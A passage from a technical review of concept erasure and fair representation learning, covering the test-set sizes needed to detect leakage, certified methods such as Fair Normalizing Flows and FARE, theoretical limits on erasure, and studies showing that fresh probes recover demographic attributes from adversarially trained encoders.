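Once the eraser is finished, a fresh probe needs enough test data for its score to mean anything. With balanced classes, a probe that has learned nothing scores 50% on average over n test examples, with a standard deviation of 0.5/√n. A one-sided test at the 5% level reports a leak when the score exceeds 50% by 1.645 standard deviations. For a probe with true accuracy a to pass that mark 80% of the time, the test needs

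n = [ (1.645 · 0.5 + 0.842 · √(a(1 − a))) / (a − 0.5) ]²

| True accuracy | Leakage | Test examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50.5% | 0.5 points | about 61,800 |
| 51% | 1 point | about 15,500 |
| 52% | 2 points | about 3,900 |
| 55% | 5 points | about 620 |
| 60% | 10 points | about 150 |

Detecting half as much leakage requires four times as much data, so a null result on a small test set is weak evidence. If a probe scores exactly 50% on 620 examples, its true accuracy could still be 53%.

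Trying many probes makes false alarms more likely. Suppose an auditor tests 20 unrelated probes on a perfectly erased representation, each at the 5% level. The chance that at least one appears to find the concept is 64%. A standard correction is to test each probe at the 0.25% level instead, but this raises the number of examples needed to detect accuracy one percentage point above chance from 15,500 to about 33,300. The auditor can avoid this increase by choosing the best probe on validation data and testing only that one.

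Unequal group sizes also make measured fairness gaps less precise. *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2025) derives bounds on how far a fairness gap measured on a sample can differ from its population value. For a given sample size, the bounds are tightest when the groups are equal in size. To illustrate the effect of group size, when a classifier's true "yes" rate is near one half in both groups, the measured difference in "yes" rates has a standard error of 1 percentage point with 5,000 examples per group. The standard error rises to 1.7 points with 1,000 examples in one group and 9,000 in the other.

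These figures cover only the test set. A probe also needs training data to find the leak, and learning a faint signal spread over many dimensions can take far more data than verifying it. Suppose the groups are Gaussian clouds in 768 dimensions, with unit variance in every direction and means far enough apart for the best classifier to reach 51%. A probe that estimates the difference between the means from 250,000 training examples will reach only about 50.4%, because errors in the 768 estimated coordinates obscure most of the signal. Detecting that 0.4-point leak would then take more than 90,000 test examples. A probe accuracy of 50% can therefore result from too little training data as easily as from successful erasure.

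### A certificate needs more than a failed discriminator

All of this measures one trained probe, however large the test set. Some recent work on image generators extends such results to all classifiers without enough justification. *FADE* (2025), which removes concepts from flow models, infers that if its discriminator cannot exceed 55% accuracy, the total variation distance between outputs with and without the concept is at most 0.1. That inference holds only if the discriminator is the best possible classifier. If one trained network reaches 55%, the distance is at least 0.1 and could be as high as 1. *Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) also states its limit on residual leakage in terms of a discriminator's error, so that limit is only as reliable as the discriminator.

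A certificate that covers every classifier must bound the performance of the best possible one, which picks the more probable group at every z. For an ordinary neural encoder, nobody can compute those probabilities, because many inputs may map to the same z. Two methods from ETH Zurich avoid this problem by restricting the encoder.

### Fair Normalizing Flows: encoders with computable densities

Balunović, Ruoss and Vechev (2021), in *Fair Normalizing Flows*, used invertible encoders. A normalizing flow is a neural network whose every step can run backwards and whose stretching of space is easy to calculate. They train one flow for each group, f₀ and f₁. If p_a is the density of the inputs in group a, the density of the representations is

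p_a(f_a⁻¹(z)) · |det ∂f_a⁻¹(z)/∂z|

The determinant accounts for how much the flow stretches or compresses the space around z. Comparing the two densities at z gives the optimal adversary's prediction there. Averaging its predictions over samples from each group gives an estimate of the total variation distance Δ, and no classifier can exceed a balanced accuracy of (1 + Δ)/2. The paper's sample-size formula requires about 87,400 samples per group for an estimate within 0.01 at 95% confidence. When the input densities are available as a model, generating these samples requires only computing time.

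Total variation is hard to minimise by gradient descent because the optimal adversary's outputs jump between 0 and 1. Training therefore minimises a smooth upper bound, the sum of the KL divergences in both directions, plus the task loss. For categorical data, no training is necessary. Sorting the possible inputs by their probability in each group, then pairing inputs of the same rank across groups, gives the smallest Δ that any invertible encoder can reach.

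The method has two demanding requirements. The user must know which group each person belongs to, because that decides which flow to apply, and must estimate the input densities accurately, because the certificate depends on them. If each estimated density is within ε/2 of the true one in total variation, the true Δ exceeds the calculated one by at most ε, but Balunović and colleagues concede that the exact constants are often intractable. They checked the bounds by attacking their representations with a network of two hidden layers, and its results stayed below the calculated limits. This is useful evidence, but it again comes from only one kind of probe.

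Balunović and colleagues compared their method with three adversarial ones on Adult, a dataset from the 1994 US census used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. For each adversarial method, they trained attackers from the adversary's own family and then from outside it.

| Method | Task accuracy | Attacker from the training family | Unseen attacker | Certified limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
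| Adversarial Forgetting | 85.99% | 66.68% | 74.50% | none |
| MaxEnt-ARL | 85.90% | 50.00% | 85.18% | none |
| LAFTR | 86.09% | 72.05% | 84.58% | none |
| Fair Normalizing Flows | 84.43% | not applicable | 59.56% | 61.12% |

MaxEnt-ARL gave the most misleading result. Networks from its own family, with two hidden layers of 64 units, scored exactly 50%, but an attacker that first applied simple preprocessing to the representations scored 85%. If that preprocessing was linear, a network from the original family could have included it in its first layer, so the failure was due to optimisation. For LAFTR, approximation error is a more likely cause, because the adversary had a single hidden layer of 8 units and the successful attacker had three layers of 200.

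The certified method lowered task accuracy by about 1.5 points, and its attacker's accuracy still exceeded 50% by almost 10 points. Task accuracy fell further on other datasets. On Health, a set of insurance records, the method reduced the demographic parity gap (the difference between groups in how often a classifier predicts the positive class) from 0.39 to 0.08, while accuracy fell by 3.9%. On Crime, where the label and the sensitive attribute are strongly related, lowering Δ from 1.00 to 0.23 cut accuracy from 85% to 69%. That Δ still allows a probe with 61.5% balanced accuracy.

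A small example from the same paper shows that adversarial training can fail even when a good solution exists. One group forms two clusters around (−3, 3) and (3, 3), the other around (−3, −3) and (3, −3), and the label depends on whether the two coordinates have the same sign. Multiplying the second group's coordinates by −1 places it exactly on top of the first while keeping the labels separate, so perfect erasure is possible with almost no loss of accuracy in predicting the label. Over 100 random starts, adversarial training rarely found such a solution, while the flows found one reliably.

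### FARE: representations with finitely many values

*FARE* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2022) removes the need for densities by limiting the encoder to k different outputs. The encoder is a decision tree that splits people by features such as age and education, and everyone in the same leaf, or cell, receives the same representation. Training selects splits that make each cell uniform in the task label but mixed in the sensitive attribute, and a weight γ sets the balance between the two criteria.

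With finitely many cells, the optimal adversary can do no better than name the relatively more common group in each cell. Its balanced accuracy is

½ · [ max(P(z₁), Q(z₁)) + … + max(P(z_k), Q(z_k)) ]

and each term is a proportion that we can estimate by counting. Three steps turn the counts into a guarantee.

1. The training set gives a confidence interval for the overall share of each group.
2. A validation set that played no part in building the tree gives an upper limit on the adversary's success in every cell, with the permitted error divided among the k cells.
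3. A test set shows how common each cell is, and Hoeffding's inequality bounds the error in the resulting average.

If S is the resulting upper bound on balanced accuracy, then T = 2S − 1 is an upper bound on the demographic parity gap of every classifier that could be trained on the representations. The paper sets the total chance of error at 5%.

Suppose men and women are equally common and there are three cells. The first holds 40% of people and is evenly mixed, the second holds 40% and is 60% men, and the third holds 20% and is 70% women. The best possible balanced accuracy is 0.4 · 50% + 0.4 · 60% + 0.2 · 70% = 58%. If a developer observes these proportions in validation and test sets of 10,000 people each, and already knows the overall shares, the margins raise the certified limit to about 60.4%. With 1,000 people in each set, the limit is about 66%. More cells would preserve more detail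 about each person, but would widen the margins because each cell would hold fewer people.

Jovanović and colleagues say a practical certificate must hold with high probability for a finite sample, assume nothing about the data distribution or the later classifier, and give a non-trivial bound on real data. They argue that Fair Normalizing Flows, which two of them helped to develop, doesn't meet the requirement on the data distribution, because density estimates come with guarantees only under restrictive smoothness conditions. FARE assumes only that the samples are independent and come from the population where the representations will be used.

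On its main benchmarks, FARE's best accuracy was at most 1.5% below that of a classifier with no fairness constraint. One encoder on Health, with 79.3% accuracy, had a certificate of 39.1%. A one-hidden-layer network trained on its representations had a parity gap of 26.2%. The researchers then trained 24 other classifiers of various kinds on the same representations, half for accuracy and half to be as unfair as possible. Some were clearly more unfair than the original network, but all had parity gaps below 39.1%.

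These limits are loose by the standards of concept erasure. A certificate of 39.1% allows a probe to identify the group with up to 69.6% balanced accuracy. When the researchers reused representations for new tasks on Health, some certificates reached 73%, which allows up to 86.5%. Both methods were also designed for tabular data with a modest number of features. Dividing a language model's embeddings into a few cells would discard most of their content, and estimating densities in hundreds of dimensions is much harder than in ten. Balunović and colleagues warn that the effects of poor density estimates are largely unexplored, particularly for high-dimensional data.

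### Certificates since 2025

*Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lets the user choose the limit in advance. Its framework, FRG, trains an encoder on one part of the data, then trains an independent adversary on the finished representations and measures the adversary's success on a held-out part. If the upper end of the confidence interval exceeds the user's limit, FRG returns "No Solution Found". It does not try a second encoder on the same held-out data, because with repeated attempts one would eventually pass by luck.

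FRG's guarantee assumes an optimal adversary, but in practice the adversary is a trained network. FRG controls the sampling error in measuring this network's performance, but not the error from missing a better adversary, so it does not protect against a probe from a stronger family. Luo and colleagues considered theoretical bounds that avoid the assumption of an optimal adversary, but found them too loose to be practical. FARE's certificates avoid it, but they were often several times larger than the limits Luo and colleagues wanted.

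The FRG experiments do show the benefit of held-out testing. On Adult, with limits of 0.04 to 0.16, FRG met the chosen limit in at least 90% of 20 runs. Four of the six older methods met their limits on validation data but often exceeded them on test data for the same task. However, 20 runs is a small sample for checking a 90% guarantee. A method with a true failure rate of 20% would still fail at most twice in about one in five sets of 20 runs.

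*FairSplit* (2026) proves that a predictor's parity gap is at most a constant times the square root of the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), a kernel measure of statistical dependence, between the predictor's outputs and the sensitive attribute. The constant is 2.8 for two equal groups and 7.9 when one group makes up 10% of the population. The inequality holds for any predictor, but it depends on the HSIC measured on that predictor's own outputs. The final theorem applies it to a linear classifier on a masked part of the representation, so it does not bound the parity gap of a nonlinear probe. The conditional autoencoder of Simai and colleagues has a guarantee against all probes, but only if independence holds exactly in the population.

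Adding random noise is the most dependable way to get a bound that holds for every classifier. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (2026) adds a random mask to the vectors that a user sends to a cloud model, and bounds the total variation distance between the distributions of any two masked vectors, whatever the attacker's computing power. The bound tightens as the mask's range grows. Local differential privacy is a more general guarantee of this kind. It requires that the probability of any output differ by a factor of at most e^ε between any two inputs. No probe for any concept can then exceed a balanced accuracy of e^ε/(1 + e^ε), which is 55% for ε = 0.2.

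Such noise also hides everything else. *Concept-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Defending Embedding Inversion Attacks* (2026) notes that local differential privacy often makes text embeddings much less useful. A weaker version protects similar inputs more strongly than dissimilar ones, but its usual mechanism still adds equal noise in all directions, including those unrelated to the concept.

### What perfect erasure must cost

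Part of the loss in accuracy comes from the data, and no better method can remove it. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, calculated the minimum. Let π₀ and π₁ be the shares of the two groups that truly have the label "yes". After perfect erasure, any classifier answers "yes" for the same share r of both groups. Its error rate in group 0 is then at least |π₀ − r|, and in group 1 at least |π₁ − r|. Therefore

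error in group 0 + error in group 1 ≥ |π₀ − π₁|

In the Adult data, 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women have high incomes. After perfect erasure of gender, a classifier's error rates for the two groups must add up to at least 19.7%, the difference between those percentages, so at least one group must have an error rate of 9.85% or more. If erasure is imperfect, the lower bound on the sum falls by the total variation distance between the groups' representations.

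The minimum is a poor guide to how much accuracy a given method will lose, because real classifiers make mistakes even without erasure. Zhao and Gordon trained networks on the Adult dataset with increasing weight on an adversary that predicted gender.

| Weight on the adversary | Overall error | Sum of group errors | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 15.7% | 27.5% | 0.189 |
| 1 | 16.2% | 28.6% | 0.113 |
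| 5 | 16.6% | 29.5% | 0.032 |
| 50 | 20.1% | 36.0% | 0.028 |

Raising the weight to 5 removed most of the parity gap and lowered overall accuracy by less than one point. Raising it to 50 lowered accuracy by another 3.5 points and reduced the gap by 0.004, which is smaller than the sampling error on a test set of 15,060 people. Always predicting a low income would give an error of 24.6%, so at a weight of 50 the network had lost half of its advantage over a constant guess. The parity gap describes only one income classifier, and a probe for gender might have recovered much more information about gender from the same representations.

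*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) asks how much information of any kind can survive, when no particular task is in view. Let X be the original representation, A the concept and Z the erased version, computed from X alone. If Z contains no information about A, then

I(Z; X) = I(Z; X | A) ≤ H(X | A)

The loss is therefore at least the information that X had about the concept, which is at most one bit for a concept with two values. For 1,024 equally likely words, half masculine and half feminine, up to 9 of the original 10 bits could survive. The paper reaches this limit by pairing each word in one group with a word of equal probability in the other and giving both the same code. If the probabilities don't match, erasure can still be perfect, but it needs a randomised mapping and loses more information.

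A high total can still be useless for a task, because the limit allows the function to give female nurses and male surgeons the same code. Someone who knew the person's gender could recover the profession from that code, but a classifier that sees only the code could not. Balunović and colleagues ran into this problem when they paired categorical inputs by probability, and had to give up some fairness to keep inputs with different labels apart.

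The theorem also assumes that there are finitely many possible representations and that each belongs to only one concept group. The experiments on GloVe word vectors and OpenAI text embeddings had to use distributions estimated from samples, so the guarantee of *perfect* erasure depends on the same kind of density estimate as the guarantee of Fair Normalizing Flows. The method leaked less than earlier ones at similar utility, but this leakage was measured with a trained classifier.

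Some applications need to protect more than one named concept. In *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning*, Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues (2024) studied whether a representation can reveal what the task requires and nothing else. A correct task label already reveals something about every attribute that correlates with it, so they counted as leakage only what the representation reveals beyond the label. They measured both utility and leakage as the factor by which the representation improves accuracy over the best guess without it.

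They proved that, if every input leaves some uncertainty about its label, the worst leakage over all possible attributes is at least as large as the utility. If a representation raises task accuracy from 50% to 80%, a factor of 1.6, then there is some attribute that an attacker who already knows the label can guess more accurately by a factor of 1.6, or arbitrarily close to it. The theorem does not identify this attribute. A useful representation can therefore still erase gender completely, but it cannot be guaranteed to erase everything sensitive.

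Stadler and colleagues tested this on 13,143 photographs of faces with labels such as "smiling" and "attractive". For each task, they found the attribute that leaked most, then retrained the network with gradient reversal to hide it. They attacked the representation with a random forest, a classifier family quite different from the neural adversary used in training. Hiding an attribute reduced what the forest could recover about it, so some of the protection carried over to an unseen family. But in every case the forest could still recover another attribute, whose leakage exceeded the representation's utility for its task.

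## Freshly trained attackers against adversarially trained encoders

Elazar and Goldberg trained new classifiers on the output of their frozen encoders, using the same architecture as the adversary. In each of four pairs of task and concept, the new classifier recovered a concept that the adversary seemed no longer able to predict.

### What the attackers recovered from tweets

Elazar and Goldberg's encoder was an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a tweet word by word and ends with a vector of 300 numbers. The adversary and the attacker were both networks with one hidden layer of 300 units. For race they used the DIAL tweets. For gender and age they used PAN16, a collection of tweets by 436 people, labeled using their LinkedIn profiles. Each experiment had at least 160,000 training tweets and 10,000 development tweets, balanced so that a constant guess scores 50%. The attacker was trained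 on the same tweets as the encoder. Elazar and Goldberg call this the worst case for an attacker because the adversary had already been trained on those representations.

In the sentiment experiment, the adversary's accuracy fell early in training and then fluctuated around 50%. After 50 passes through the data it was 49.0%, while a new attacker trained on the frozen encoder reached 56.0%. The other pairs showed the same pattern.

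| Task and concept | Attacker, ordinary encoder | Attacker, adversarial encoder | Share of leakage removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 59% |
| Mention, race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 39% |
| Mention, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 16% |
| Mention, age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 22% |

Adversarial training therefore removed some information, but for gender and age it removed less than a quarter of what an attacker could find. A developer who checked only the adversary's performance would have reported complete success in all four cases.

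Adversarial training did not remove the protected information even from the encoder's representations of its own training tweets, so overfitting alone does not explain the leakage. Elazar and Goldberg trained attackers on 90% of those tweets and scored them on the remaining 10%. If the encoder had removed this information from the training tweets and only failed to generalize to others, the attackers should have scored about 50%, but they scored between 58.1% and 64.3%. On 166,000 further tweets not used in adversarial training, an attacker identified race with 59.7% accuracy, compared with 56.0% on the development set.

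To locate the leak, they combined parts of two encoders, an ordinary one and their best adversarial one. Word vectors from the ordinary encoder with the recurrent part of the adversarial one gave an attacker 59.3% accuracy. The opposite combination gave 67.8%, so most of the leak came from the way the network combined words. The word vectors contributed too, and rare words seem to be one reason. Tweets that nearly all of ten attackers classified correctly by race contained rarer words than tweets that split the attackers evenly. A spelling such as "Bestfrand" appears so rarely in training that its vector gets few updates from the adversary.

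### How the signal and the adversary can chase each other

A game with two variables shows how an adversary can sit at chance while the signal survives. Let the representation be one number, equal to +a for one concept group and −a for the other, plus some noise. The adversary multiplies this number by a weight w and reads a positive result as the first group. Its success grows with the product aw. The adversary tries to raise aw by adjusting w, and the encoder tries to lower it by adjusting a. If both follow their gradients continuously, then

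dw/dt = a
da/dt = −w

The quantity a² + w² is constant because its rate of change is 2w · a + 2a · (−w) = 0. The two variables therefore move around a circle of radius r, with a = r · cos t and w = r · sin t.

At t = 0 the signal is at its largest, a = r, and the adversary gives it no weight. Over the next quarter of the cycle, the adversary learns to use the signal while the encoder shrinks it, until a = 0 and w = r. The concept is gone at that moment, but the adversary's weight is now large, so the encoder's gradient pushes a past zero and the signal returns with its sign reversed. The adversary still has a positive weight, so it now predicts the wrong group more often than the right one. Its weight then falls, reaching zero when the reversed signal reaches full strength.

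The adversary's accuracy averages 50% over a full cycle, whatever the radius. When w = 0, it makes the same prediction for everyone and its loss equals that of a constant guess, even though the signal is at its peak. Once the encoder is frozen, a is fixed, so a new attacker only has to learn its sign. If r = 0.15 and the noise is standard normal, an attacker on an encoder frozen at w = 0 reaches 56.0%, the same as in the sentiment experiment. On an encoder frozen a quarter of a cycle later, it would get 50%.

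Real training departs from this picture in several ways, some of which help the eraser:

- Updates come in finite steps. If both sides update at once with step size η, each step multiplies a² + w² by 1 + η², so the circle becomes an outward spiral.
- The adversary's cross-entropy loss discourages large weights on a noisy signal, and weight decay does the same. This adds a term −kw to dw/dt. The quantity a² + w² then shrinks at the rate 2kw², and the spiral closes in on a = 0, which is successful erasure.
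- The encoder also serves the task. If the signal helps with the task, da/dt gains a constant push b, and with the damping term the system settles at w = b and a = kb. Some of the signal stays for good, and the adversary ends slightly above chance.
- A real encoder has hundreds of directions in which to put the signal, and can move it to a new one each time the adversary catches up.

The game illustrates optimisation error, since the adversary's family always contains the right answer. It is less certain that the game describes the tweet encoders. A cycle would produce accuracy that fluctuates around 50%, and the adversary's 49.0% is consistent with a weight that lags behind the signal, although on 10,000 tweets this is only two standard errors below chance. An adversary stuck in a poor solution could produce a similar curve.

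### Bigger adversaries, larger penalties and ensembles

Strengthening the adversary did not consistently help. Elazar and Goldberg kept the attacker at 300 hidden units and gave the adversary between 500 and 8,000. For race on the sentiment task, none of the larger adversaries did better than the original. For gender, the best adversary had 8,000 units and lowered the attacker's accuracy from 58.5% to 55.4%. For age, the best had 500 units, and the two largest did worse than no adversary at all.

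Raising λ, the weight on fooling the adversary, gave equally uneven results. On the sentiment task, λ = 3 raised the attacker's accuracy from 56.0% to 60.2%, and at λ = 5 the encoder no longer learned the task.

They also trained several adversaries at once, each with different random starting weights, and added up their losses, in the hope that different adversaries might use different aspects of the text. On the sentiment task, the attacker scored 57.4% with two adversaries, 56.5% with three and 54.8% with five. With five, task accuracy stayed at chance for the first five passes through the data, and with ten the model could not learn the task. The gain from five adversaries is also uncertain. The difference between 56.0% and 54.8% is about 1.7 standard errors if we treat the two scores as independent, and 54.8% is the best of more than a dozen settings compared on the same development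 tweets.

The circling game suggests why strengthening the adversary may achieve so little. With k identical adversaries, the cycle runs √k times faster, but a signal that starts at a = r still swings between r and −r. Giving a single adversary k times the learning speed has the same effect, so an ensemble can help only if its members learn different functions. The cycling stops only if the adversary gets close to its best response after every encoder step, because w then always has the same sign as a and the encoder steadily reduces the signal. Elazar and Goldberg tried giving the adversary a head start of several epochs and resetting its weights at intervals, and neither improved on the other methods. But a head start brings the adversary to its optimum only once, before the encoder starts updating.

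Their datasets were balanced, which made erasure easier than it would be in practice. In another version, one racial group wrote most of the happy tweets and the other most of the sad ones, so race helped to predict sentiment. To prevent the attacker from inferring race from sentiment, they trained and tested it on balanced tweets. It predicted race with 73.5% accuracy from the ordinary encoder and 60.6% from the adversarial one. Every larger adversary raised the attacker's accuracy, to between 63.8% and 69.4%. With an ensemble of two adversaries it was 70.8%, and with five it was 58.6%.

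### Older results came from weaker attackers

Some earlier papers had reported representations that contained much less information about the protected attribute. Moyer and colleagues tried to reproduce one of these results, from an adversarial method that Xie and colleagues published in 2017. On the Adult census data, where always guessing the more common gender is right 67.5% of the time, a new network with the published adversary's architecture predicted gender with 88.8% accuracy, although the adversary trained alongside the encoder had predicted it badly. They concluded that the encoder and adversary had become stuck in a local minimum, and that a poorly trained adversary gives the encoder poor gradients.

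They acknowledge that they may have accidentally built a stronger attacker. But they reproduced the published leakage of another method, the variational fair autoencoder, when they attacked it with logistic regression as its inventors had. When they attacked it with the larger network, it leaked as badly as the adversarial encoder, at 88.2%. Their own method replaces the adversary with a penalty on mutual information. It limited the attacker to 77.6%, which is still 10 points of leakage, and predicted income slightly better than the adversarial encoder.

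Song and Shmatikov (2019), in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, explained Xie and colleagues' results in the same way. Xie and colleagues had attacked the representations with logistic regression, a weaker classifier than the network they used as the adversary. Such an attacker can fail simply because the encoder has learned to defeat a stronger classifier. Song and Shmatikov used an attacker with the same architecture as the adversary, with hidden layers of 256 and 128 units, and tested it on seven datasets. In the table, "censored" means trained against the adversary.

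| Dataset and attribute | Majority baseline | Attacker, uncensored | Attacker, censored | Task accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health, age band | 16.0% | 32.5% | 32.0% | 84.3%, 80.2% |
| UTKFace, race | 42.5% | 62.2% | 53.3% | 90.4%, 90.2% |
| FaceScrub, identity | 1.4% | 33.7% | 30.2% | 98.8%, 97.9% |
| Places365, type of scene | 1.4% | 31.0% | 12.6% | 91.4%, 90.8% |
| Twitter, author | 6.9% | 38.5% | 34.3% | 76.2%, 58.0% |
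| Yelp, author | 15.9% | 33.1% | 27.3% | 57.8%, 56.8% |
| PIPA, same photo or not | 68.5% | 88.0% | 70.0% | 77.3%, 52.0% |

The results vary widely between datasets. On Places365, where the task is to tell indoor from outdoor scenes, censoring removed more than half of the leakage with almost no loss of accuracy. On Health, it removed 3% of the leakage and lowered accuracy by four points. PIPA is the only dataset where censoring came close to complete erasure, and there the encoder lost a third of its accuracy at recognising faces. The leakage figures are relative to an uncensored model rather than the adversary's final score, so they measure how much leakage censoring removed but not how far the adversary's score understated what remained.

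Stronger censoring lowered task accuracy on FaceScrub and Twitter while the attacker lost little or no accuracy, and on UTKFace and Yelp the attacker's accuracy rose. Song and Shmatikov suggest that the adversary may have come to dominate training, making stronger censoring counterproductive.

Even testing with an attacker that matches the adversary can underestimate the leak. Song and Shmatikov trained an auxiliary network to predict the attribute from the original inputs, without censoring. They then trained a small second network to convert each censored representation into an approximation of the auxiliary network's features for the same input, and gave the attacker the converted version. This raised the attacker's accuracy from 53.3% to 59.4% on UTKFace, recovering more than half of what censoring had hidden, and from 12.6% to 19.7% on Places365. The conversion adds no information about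 the attribute, but the auxiliary features provide a much richer training signal than the attribute labels alone.

An adversary also can't train an encoder to hide an attribute that doesn't vary in the training data. When Song and Shmatikov trained gender classifiers on faces of a single race, attackers could still infer the race of new faces from four groups with about 61% to 62% accuracy, almost the same as for a classifier trained on all four groups. Censoring one layer offers little protection if an attacker has the whole network. On FaceScrub, with a moderate penalty on the last layer, a network built on the earlier layers still identified people up to 7.4 percentage points more accurately than one trained from scratch on the same small dataset.

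### When the task gives the concept away

In most real data, the task and the concept are correlated. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proved that a linear adversary can then predict the concept exactly as well from an encoder that does not use it as from one that does, while the encoder that uses it performs the task better.

Suppose each person has a profession feature and a gender feature, and the encoder must combine them into one number. There are four kinds of people:

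| Person | Profession feature | Gender feature | Clean encoder | Mixed encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male surgeon | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.4 |
| Female surgeon | 3 | −1 | 3 | 1.8 |
| Male nurse | −3 | 1 | −3 | −1.8 |
| Female nurse | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1.4 |

The clean encoder outputs only the profession feature, while the mixed encoder outputs 0.8 times the profession feature plus 0.6 times the gender feature. Under both encoders, splitting the output at zero identifies everyone's profession correctly but gender for exactly half of the people, so the adversary's accuracy is 50%. The mixed encoder gives the profession classifier a wider margin, because the people closest to the boundary are 1.4 away from it instead of 1. Training that rewards a wide margin will therefore add gender to the encoder's output without changing the adversary's accuracy.

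This works because gender and profession agree for the people nearest the boundary, the male surgeon and the female nurse. Kumar and colleagues prove the general result for linear classifiers on fixed features, with profession and gender features in separate coordinates. With further assumptions about the points nearest the boundary, they show that the mixed encoder also has the lower total adversarial loss, which is what training minimizes.

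Kumar and colleagues dropped these assumptions in their experiments, which used the language model RoBERTa. In one dataset the task was to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and the concept was the presence of negation words such as "nobody" and "never". They varied how often the concept and the task label agreed, from 50% upwards. To measure a classifier's reliance on the concept, they tested it on examples where the usual correlation breaks, such as contradictions without negation. They then compared its accuracy with that of a classifier trained on data in which the concept never varied. If the comparison classifier gets 80% of these examples right and the tested one gets 60%, the score is 1 − 60/80 = 0.25. Adversarial training lowered this score for negation but left it well above zero. In two Twitter datasets, with gender and race as the concepts, it made no significant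 difference. When they began with a classifier that did not use negation, adversarial training made it start using negation.

Kumar and colleagues also warn against reading too much into a successful attack. If task and concept agree in 80% of examples, an attacker can score 80% on the concept by recovering the task label, even if the encoder has removed the concept completely. In the negation experiment, the probe's accuracy stopped falling at about the rate at which task and concept agreed, and a score at that level doesn't show whether removal worked. They add that a representation may contain a concept that the task classifier never uses, so Elazar and Goldberg's attackers did not prove that decisions depended on race.

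That criticism is weaker when an attacker can read the representations. The correlation also can't explain Elazar and Goldberg's main results, because in their balanced tweets the task label is independent of race, gender and age.

### Attackers on new authors and new kinds of text

PAN16 contains up to 1,000 tweets from each of 436 people, so a random split puts the same people in the training and development sets. An attacker may then score well by recognising individuals or their favourite topics. Barrett, Kementchedjhieva, Elazar and colleagues (2019) examined this for gender and age in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited*. They trained attackers on PAN16 as before, then tested them on tweets by PAN16 users absent from training and on text from other sources.

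| Test set | Gender, ordinary encoder | Gender, adversarial encoder | Age, ordinary encoder | Age, adversarial encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAN16, new authors | 56.8% | 53.7% | 67.9% | 53.5% |
| 100 other Twitter users | 50.9% | 52.6% | not tested | not tested |
| Crowdflower tweets | 51.6% | 50.7% | not tested | not tested |
| Blogs | 50.9% | 50.0% | 50.6% | 55.1% |
| Hotel reviews | 50.4% | 49.3% | 51.0% | 50.3% |
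| Other social media | 50.3% | 48.3% | 50.3% | 50.2% |

Outside PAN16, most scores are close to 50%. Barrett and colleagues concluded that the attackers had relied on correlations specific to one sample, which would not bias decisions about other people. The researchers also showed 28 volunteers ten of the most confidently classified tweets, and the volunteers could not tell the men's from the women's.

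The table supports the narrower conclusion that recognising individual authors does not account for all of the leakage. On new PAN16 authors, the attackers still did significantly better than chance after adversarial training. On blogs, the attacker predicted age better from the adversarial encoder than from the ordinary one, and this result was also significant. The 52.6% for gender on the other Twitter users would be decisive if the 49,600 tweets were independent, but it is hard to interpret because they come from only 100 people.

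Attackers on the ordinary encoder also failed on the new sources. Nobody had tried to erase anything from that encoder, so their failure is weak evidence about adversarial training. It shows that attackers trained on PAN16 do not transfer to blogs or hotel reviews. An opponent with some labelled blogs would train a new attacker on them, which Barrett and colleagues did not test. They describe their finding as "orthogonal" to the main claim of the 2018 paper, that adversarial training does not always remove bias.

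The 59.7% result for race on unseen tweets still holds. The DIAL corpus has 2.8 million authors, so the attacker is much less likely to have succeeded by recognising individual authors than in PAN16. An accidental pattern in the training tweets would not have carried over to 166,000 new ones, although these came from the same corpus.

### Attackers from other classifier families

Three further studies used attackers that differed in form from the adversary. *Exploiting Multiple EEG Data Domains with Adversarial Learning* (Bethge, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2022) pooled four EEG datasets labelled with emotions and trained an encoder to hide which dataset a recording came from. This is a domain-adversarial problem in the original sense, and the adversary was a single layer of weights. It identified the dataset more than half of the time without adversarial training, but its accuracy fell to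 the chance level of 25% when the encoder was trained adversarially.

After every epoch they also fitted a naive Bayes classifier, which models each coordinate of the representation separately within each group. Its usual form for continuous data estimates a mean and a variance for each coordinate, so it can detect differences in spread that a linear adversary misses. But it ignores correlations between coordinates, so it is not a very strong attacker. Its accuracy fell as λ rose, so some of the protection carried over to a different kind of classifier. It is less clear how much leakage remained, because the abstract describes a 35% suppression of leakage while the conclusion describes a representation with "35% leakage". If the second figure is the attacker's accuracy, it is 10 points above chance. The encoder was also not very useful for its task, classifying three emotions with 40.5% accuracy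 where guessing would give 33.3%.

Paul, Ferrari and colleagues (2026), in *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability*, predicted the age of mice from gene activity while trying to hide sex, tissue, sequencing platform and the study that supplied the sample. To strengthen the adversary, they gave it a shared network of 256-unit layers with a separate branch for each attribute, and updated it five times for every two adversarial updates of the encoder. The adversary's predictions became steadily less correlated with the true attributes during training, but logistic regression on the finished representations still recovered all four attributes better than it did with shuffled labels. Increasing the adversarial penalty usually, but not always, reduced this leakage.

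Approximation error is an unlikely cause, since a network of that size can closely approximate logistic regression. Paul and colleagues point to the conflict between hiding an attribute and predicting age when the two are correlated. This would explain why the encoder kept the information, but not why the stronger classifier missed what a weaker one found. Optimisation is a more likely cause. Paul and colleagues also chose which version of each encoder to keep by its error in predicting age, without considering how well it hid the attributes. If the attribute signal rises and falls during training, as in the circling game, they could easily have chosen a version near a peak.

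One result seems to suggest that the form of the attacker hardly matters. In *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) trained a network to name the objects in photographs of people from the COCO collection, then trained attackers to infer the person's gender from the network's output scores. A one-layer attacker reached 68.8%, two-layer attackers 70.8% and 71.0%, and a four-layer attacker 70.5%. Cutting the four-layer attacker's training data to a quarter lowered its result by only two points.

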